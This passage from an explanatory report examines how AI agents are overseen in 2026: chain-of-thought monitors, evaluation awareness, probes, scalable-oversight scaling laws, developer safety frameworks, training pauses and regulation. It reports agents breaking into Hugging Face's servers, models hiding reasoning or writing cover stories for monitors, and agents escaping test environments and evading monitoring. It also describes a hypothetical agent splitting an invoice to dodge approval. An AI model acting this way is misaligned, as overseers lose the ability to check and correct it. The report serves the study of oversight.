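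The sharpest fall was among "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% of the same group's in early 2024. So human review has not collapsed across the board. It has become thin where one person directs a lot of machine work, which is also where an unnoticed overstep is most likely. (Companies may of course treat their private code more carefully than the code they give away.)

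### Reading the chain of thought

A supervisor who can't read all of an agent's work can try to find out what the agent was thinking. Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they act. An automatic monitor, usually another AI model, can read that text as fast as the agent writes it and send anything suspicious to a person. *How AI is learning to think in secret* describes this readable reasoning as a lucky accident. Developers wanted better answers, and models gave them when they wrote down intermediate steps, which people could then read.

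*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why models tend to write out long reasoning. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which puts each word through a fixed number of layers of calculation. To work through more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. So for a hard enough problem, some of the information the model relies on must appear in its chain of thought.

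The theory leaves two gaps. A model could in principle use words with meanings that nobody else can decode, though models trained on human language have so far mostly written readable text. A model may also solve a short problem within its layers without writing anything, and a more capable model can probably solve longer problems this way.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that it depends on both the monitor and the agent. Developers can improve it by building a better monitor or by training an agent whose reasoning is easier to follow. Monitorability can also fall without any deception if the agent writes less.

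A useful monitor must catch most real cases and raise few false alarms. Suppose an agent oversteps in one job out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those jobs but also flags 1% of the other jobs. In a million jobs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000. A person reading the alerts would find a real problem in only about one of every 112, and would soon be tempted to skim them.

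An encouraging result from earlier in 2026 suggests that AI models would have trouble disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a test in which models had to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the test had more than 13,000 tasks, and the 13 models followed the instruction between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher top score, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also reports that most models stayed below 10%. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that it had used a forbidden word,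 then used the word four more times.

A model this clumsy is unlikely to be able to fake an innocent chain of thought, but its chain of thought could still look innocent if it can do the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI tested how much incriminating information GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains when it misbehaves, and the model's system card reported a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the drop is probably not just because Astra writes less. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately in one test when the testers merely told it that a monitor was present.

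OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to try. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the theory about layers would predict. It also weighed the finding against Astra's better record of respecting restrictions. That is a reasonable argument for releasing one model but a weak one in the long run, because part of the evidence that a model respects restrictions comes from reading its reasoning.

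Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that this was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". That is exaggerated as a comparison of harm, since agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But investigators could establish that those agents had knowingly left their task only because so many of them wrote that they were doing so. If agents that wrote much less carried out a similar attack, it might be impossible to tell whether they had overstepped knowingly or by mistake.

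OpenAI told Axios that it had not deliberately made Astra write less. The technology site TNW (2026) described reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company had deliberately limited what outsiders could see to improve the model's capabilities. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW noted that people on both sides of this dispute had been among the roughly 40 researchers who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* 14 months earlier, and had agreed on what should happen next.

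A later OpenAI study, which compared models from GPT-5 to Astra, suggests that the decline is partly a choice. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without detailed notes. They attributed this not only to greater capability but also to the models' design, their training and the wish to save computing power. OpenAI had previously found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. A company could therefore make its models somewhat easier to monitor by accepting slower and more expensive answers, though competition gives it a reason not to.

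In some of the same study's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor, so this kind of control is only an indirect warning sign. *Astra is hard to monitor* is much more pessimistic. It predicts that reading the chain of thought will probably never again be as easy as it is now, and that within a year it will very likely no longer serve its current purpose.

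Unreleased models may already be harder to check. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitor. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and includes no test results. With so many sources, the worry itself is unlikely to be invented, but the report is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, or whether it occurred only when testers had asked for it, as in most of OpenAI's evidence on Astra. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

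### Testing before release

Developers test a model before releasing it and assume that it will behave in much the same way afterwards. Greater capability makes this approach less reliable. Some tests are now too easy to measure what the strongest models can do, and these models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. Reinforcement learning can strengthen it by accident, because training tasks resemble tests and a model that works out how a task will be scored often earns a higher score.

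How much this matters depends on how common it becomes. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

real rate of misbehaviour = measured rate / (1 − a)

If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises 2% of tests, the real rate is almost the same. If it recognises 20.6%, the real rate is about 1.3%, and if it recognised 90%, the real rate would be 10%. Moderate test awareness is therefore a minor problem for testers, but near-total awareness would make a good result almost worthless.

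With newer models, testers have moved closer to the second situation, so Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute both treated their Astra results with caution.

The formula assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. It might behave worse, since an agent that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to worry about harming anyone. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems is an example. Evaluation awareness therefore makes both good and bad test results harder to interpret, and it does not always make a model look safer than it is.

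Test awareness is also hard to measure. Testers mostly detect it by reading the chain of thought, and a model that writes less will mention tests less often, even if it recognises just as many. A fall in measured awareness could therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests, or only that they mention them less. According to Business Standard, the study of controlled reasoning also warned that safety tests could overestimate how safe models are if the models alter their reasoning when they know somebody is monitoring it.

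More realistic tests help. OpenAI's replay of its own staff's coding tasks, for example, is harder to tell from ordinary work than an invented puzzle. But realistic tests take more work to build as the tasks get longer, because testers have to simulate days of emails, files and colleagues without a mistake that reveals the test.

### Inspecting the model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is doing by studying its internal calculations instead of what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which together determine the next word. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but they contain patterns.

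One common tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations as it gives many true and many false answers, then train a simple program to tell the two sets apart. If that works, the probe could raise an alarm while an agent at the wholesaler writes an innocent-looking payment note. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which helps show whether a pattern in them causes the behaviour or only accompanies it.

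This would be extremely useful, because it would work even if the model wrote nothing down. But a probe detects only what resembles its training examples. Researchers usually get examples of false answers by telling a model to lie, and a lie that a model produces unprompted, hours into a job, might leave a different pattern. To check that, they would need a good collection of unprompted lies, which are hard to find. Each new model also has new weights, so a probe built for the previous one can't simply be reused. And if a developer penalised the model during training whenever the probe raised an alarm, the model might learn to avoid the pattern while keeping the behaviour, which would be another case of reward hacking.

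OpenAI's account of monitorability lists activations among the things a monitor could use, along with actions and written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that, in practice, the company has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring and uses no other methods that look inside the model, although it is increasing its investment in a range of alternatives. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers think more capable models will require developers to supplement written reasoning with analysis of actions, results and internal processes. At OpenAI, at least, interpretability was not ready to replace written reasoning as a monitoring tool when that reasoning became less informative.

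### Putting a number on the capability gap

Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker supervisors, human or AI, to check the work of a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to calculate how quickly these methods fail as the gap between supervisor and system grows.

They borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each player has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the weaker player's chance of winning:

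chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

If the gap is zero, the supervisor has a 50% chance of catching a problem. The chance falls to 36% at 100 points, 24% at 200, about 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. It never reaches zero, but catching one problem in 100 is very weak supervision.

The researchers modeled oversight as games that a supervisor could win or lose. In the debate game, two AI debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and picks an answer. The judge cannot see the source text, so it has less information than the debaters. Oversight succeeds if the judge picks the correct answer. Thirteen models took part, and the questions came from four collections, with 20 from each.

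From the results, the researchers gave every model two Elo scores, one for judging and one for debating. They then compared both with the model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. They assumed that skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises in a straight line once it can, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps. On the rising part,

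game score = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, g₁ is the level at which a model starts improving at the game, E₁ is its score up to that point, and α is how many points of game skill it gains for each further point of general ability.

The slope α can matter more than the size of the gap. If judging and debating both improved one for one with general ability and started equal, a judge 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time. But in the main debate results, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly improved, probably because a more persuasive debater also faced a more persuasive opponent. A supervisor would want every check to work like that, with better AI helping the judge more than the side trying to mislead.

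For larger gaps, Engels and colleagues considered a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to work, so their success rates are multiplied together, and four links that each work 90% of the time give only a 66% chance of overall success. Using the best number of links, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success in the debate game at a gap of 400 points.

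Debate improved the judge's accuracy by less than two percentage points over a coin toss, which would pick the right side half the time, so the comparison with 9% makes the result look better than it is. The estimate also extends the fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

Engels and colleagues also calculated that if each new generation of AI brings a 5% chance that oversight fails permanently, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after 14 generations. The calculation leaves out failures that people can repair, because people stay in control after those. People recovered from every failure made public in 2026.

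There are good reasons to doubt that the debate results would carry over to supervising AI in an accounts office. The questions had known answers and two sides to choose from, whereas a real supervisor often doesn't know which question to ask. The researchers told the debaters which side to defend, so the experiment did not test a model that had learned to deceive in training. Two capable debaters might also cooperate against the judge, and some false claims are easier to argue for than the true ones. On one of the four sets of questions, better models were hardly better judges.

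Other differences favour the real supervisor. Besides reading a transcript, the head of accounts can phone the supplier, check the bank balance, delay the payment or remove the agent's access. The experiment also used models from early 2025 or before. The 51.7% is best ignored as a forecast, but comparing slopes is useful because it gives designers something to measure before they rely on a new check.

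### Whether AI helpers can close the gap

The third premise compares AI capability with what people can do using their best tools, which include AI. If a supervisor is 400 points behind an agent and an AI helper adds 300 points, the supervisor's chance of success under the formula rises from 9% to 36%. If the helpers keep improving as fast as the agents, the gap need not grow.

Checking can also be much easier than doing the work. A simple program at the wholesaler could compare the account number on every invoice with the number the supplier registered last year. It would catch bad payments to any other account, and it could be far less capable than the agent that prepared them.

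Some evidence suggests that AI helpers are useful in practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review replaced much of the human review without a visible rise in faulty code. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model to get through the transcripts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

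The same survey gives little support to the idea that AI helpers solve the problem of volume, because developers who used AI for review did not report being free of it. The researchers suspect that people adopt AI review when they have too many pull requests, so the survey can't show whether the burden would have been heavier without the helpers. The helpers also add some reading, since 89% of developers checked whether the AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

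The deeper problem is whether people can trust the helper. A helper with the same training as the agent may have the same blind spots, or may mislead the people it helps, as the Hugging Face investigators had to consider. A company can use an older or simpler model that it has better reason to trust, but that model will be further behind the agent in ability. Dario Amodei, who supports giving AI more autonomy in some kinds of work, said people may need to restrict it in alignment research, according to Business Standard. If people have to stay closely involved in that research, their reading speed becomes a limit again.

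Checking AI systems is harder for outsiders than for the companies that build them. Mills reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping their strongest models for internal use only. That would protect customers from those models, but independent testers and regulators would have to use weaker systems to check the strongest ones in the world, and only when the companies gave them access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

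## Whether developers keep to their own rules

The furniture wholesaler's agent breaks a boundary when it splits a €9,000 invoice to avoid the head of accounts. If the owner gets tired of waiting for her approval and raises the threshold for needing it from €5,000 to €10,000, the same invoice goes through without her reading it, and nobody has broken a rule. The change won't be flagged in any log, because the owner is entitled to make it.

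AI developers write the rules on which models they may train and release, and they can rewrite them. The fourth premise of the argument behind the fear is that developers will not slow down enough for safeguards to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down in 2026, sometimes at a real sacrifice, but most of the pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

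### How a safety framework works

A safety framework links a capability threshold to a test, a required safeguard and a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that.

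Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that AI produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice the earlier pace, well short of fivefold.

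OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities because better tools may later get more out of it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to sell it, because a model that can hack might attack the company's own computers. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and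 a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch found the framework's 2025 version better organised than the original but not much of a commitment, because it barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't give a number for "sufficiently".

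### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

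That was less than the halt the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out that the model was Critical, and that for a model forecast to reach that level the framework requires extra safeguards, which it was adding. The framework's wording supports this defence fairly well. But whether a company must halt then depends heavily on when it declares itself certain that a model is Critical.

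OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out the new safeguards. The company isolated model-written programs more strictly and put automatic monitors on all of Astra's tool use. By OpenAI's account, the first monitors inspect the model's internal activity at every step, which contradicts the claim in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the company uses no such method. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. All this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

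OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, the company said it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. When it declared on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, it used the 2025 threshold and mentioned no new version.

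OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the decision. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In another trial, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

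OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it called the model Critical. It says its new security requirements were in place, but no outsider decided whether they were good enough.

OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and other people who defend computer systems were to get access later. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so filters and monitors would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

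The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of the work and restrict the product. But its strictest-sounding rule, which called for a halt, resulted in only a partial pause.

### Rules that companies loosened

OpenAI had already relaxed its release rule once. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 rule allowed high-risk models with suitable protections, and OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

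The clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it has firmly established that another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, OpenAI's safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor.

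In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

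The case for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose influence without making anyone safer. The objection is that the new condition removes the pause when the race is close, which is when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. A company also has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but this turned out to be premature.

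In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public and OpenAI was now slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

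A framework also needs people to apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### The pauses and how they ended

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

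OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to break out of their test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The pause was more than symbolic, since it exposed real flaws, but those flaws also showed that the environments were still insecure weeks after the August overhaul.

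In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

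Anthropic also halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| What stopped | For how long | Position by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed under stricter controls | OpenAI |
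| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed | OpenAI |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed with internet access blocked | The Tribune; The Straits Times |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date announced with the decision | AISI had tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reuters; Help Net Security |
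| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Pause over | Anthropic |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model | Six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 | InfoCity |

The two general training pauses at OpenAI add up to about 25 days. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in that time. At the same rate, it grows by about 27% during Anthropic's six-week delay of its next flagship model. These are upper limits on how much progress the pauses prevented, because other research continued. The delay alone is therefore unlikely to have closed a wide gap between capability and oversight. The pauses may still have been far more useful than the delay alone, because repairing one hole can protect every later model that trains in the same environment.

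OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a developer can restrain itself. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both of OpenAI's training pauses had followed incidents on the real internet, but this time the company gave up a planned product because of its own test results, which is how a safety framework should work.

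### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. If both slow down, they share the market and have few accidents, and each earns 3 points a month. If only one races, it wins the customers and earns 4, and the other earns nothing. If both race, each earns only 1 because of accidents and haste.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
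| **A races** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 1, although both would rather have 3. This happens even if neither is reckless or dishonest. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

The choice changes if the two developers can check on each other. Say they agree to slow down for a year, and either will start racing as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. Keeping the agreement earns 3 points a month, or 36 over the year. Cheating unnoticed all year earns 4 a month, or 48. If inspectors expose the cheating after two months, it earns 4 a month for those two months and 1 a month for the other ten, or 18 in total. Cheating earns more than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

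The inspectors don't need any power to punish, but they do need to expose cheating quickly. If AI that speeds up its own development made a lead worth 10 points a month instead of 4, they would have to do so in under three months. A large lead would make secrecy more tempting and agreement harder at the time when slowing down mattered most.

A fine can also discourage racing, without the need for retaliation. If the expected fine for racing (its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is more than one point a month, a company does better by slowing down, whatever the other company does. Even a huge fine has no effect if no one ever imposes it.

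The example also helps explain Anthropic's condition about having a lead. If A is far enough ahead to still earn 2 points by slowing down while B races, it does better to slow down than to race for 1 point. Without the lead, A would earn nothing if it slowed down while B raced.

Real companies have other reasons to be careful, since a break-in can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. If those risks cut the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 2.5, neither company would want to race as long as it trusted the other to hold back, and the inspectors would only have to provide reassurance. That may be closer to the situation after July, when OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" without waiting for its rivals. But there are more than two companies, and some are in countries whose governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

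### What outsiders can enforce

Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These voluntary pledges could provide some of the checking that the two-company example requires, provided the evaluators can see enough and publish what they find. METR could see a great deal at Anthropic but could publish much less.

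On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that is also voluntary. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". An auditor can tell the public that a company has broken its commitments, but the accord gives nobody the power to fine the company or stop the model.

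The European Union's AI Act is binding. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A fine of 3%, about 11 days' sales, would hurt, but a company might accept it if it thought a few months' lead over its rivals would be decisive. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market probably deters developers more.

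American states have binding laws as well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November, according to WXXI News. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that these laws, together with those of Illinois, Colorado and Texas, will remain the standard companies have to meet, because the new Congress is unlikely to override them.

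Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus, meant to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democratic committee leaders have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the request is not legally binding.

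None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, would take 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. But members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for the most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has also drafted a bill that would make developers liable, regardless of their own thresholds, when their AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person, such as breaking into a company's servers.

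Some opponents of broad new powers distrust the government more than the companies. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials who can shut down a model for safety could also shut it down because they dislike what it writes. It proposes a clear threshold for action and a hearing before a judge. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI sets a far higher threshold of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the incidents made public in 2026 is known to have reached even Anthropic's lower threshold, so a government that could act only in such cases would have had to rely on other laws to address the summer's break-ins.

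No international body can impose rules on the companies either. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework with shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, Business Standard reported.
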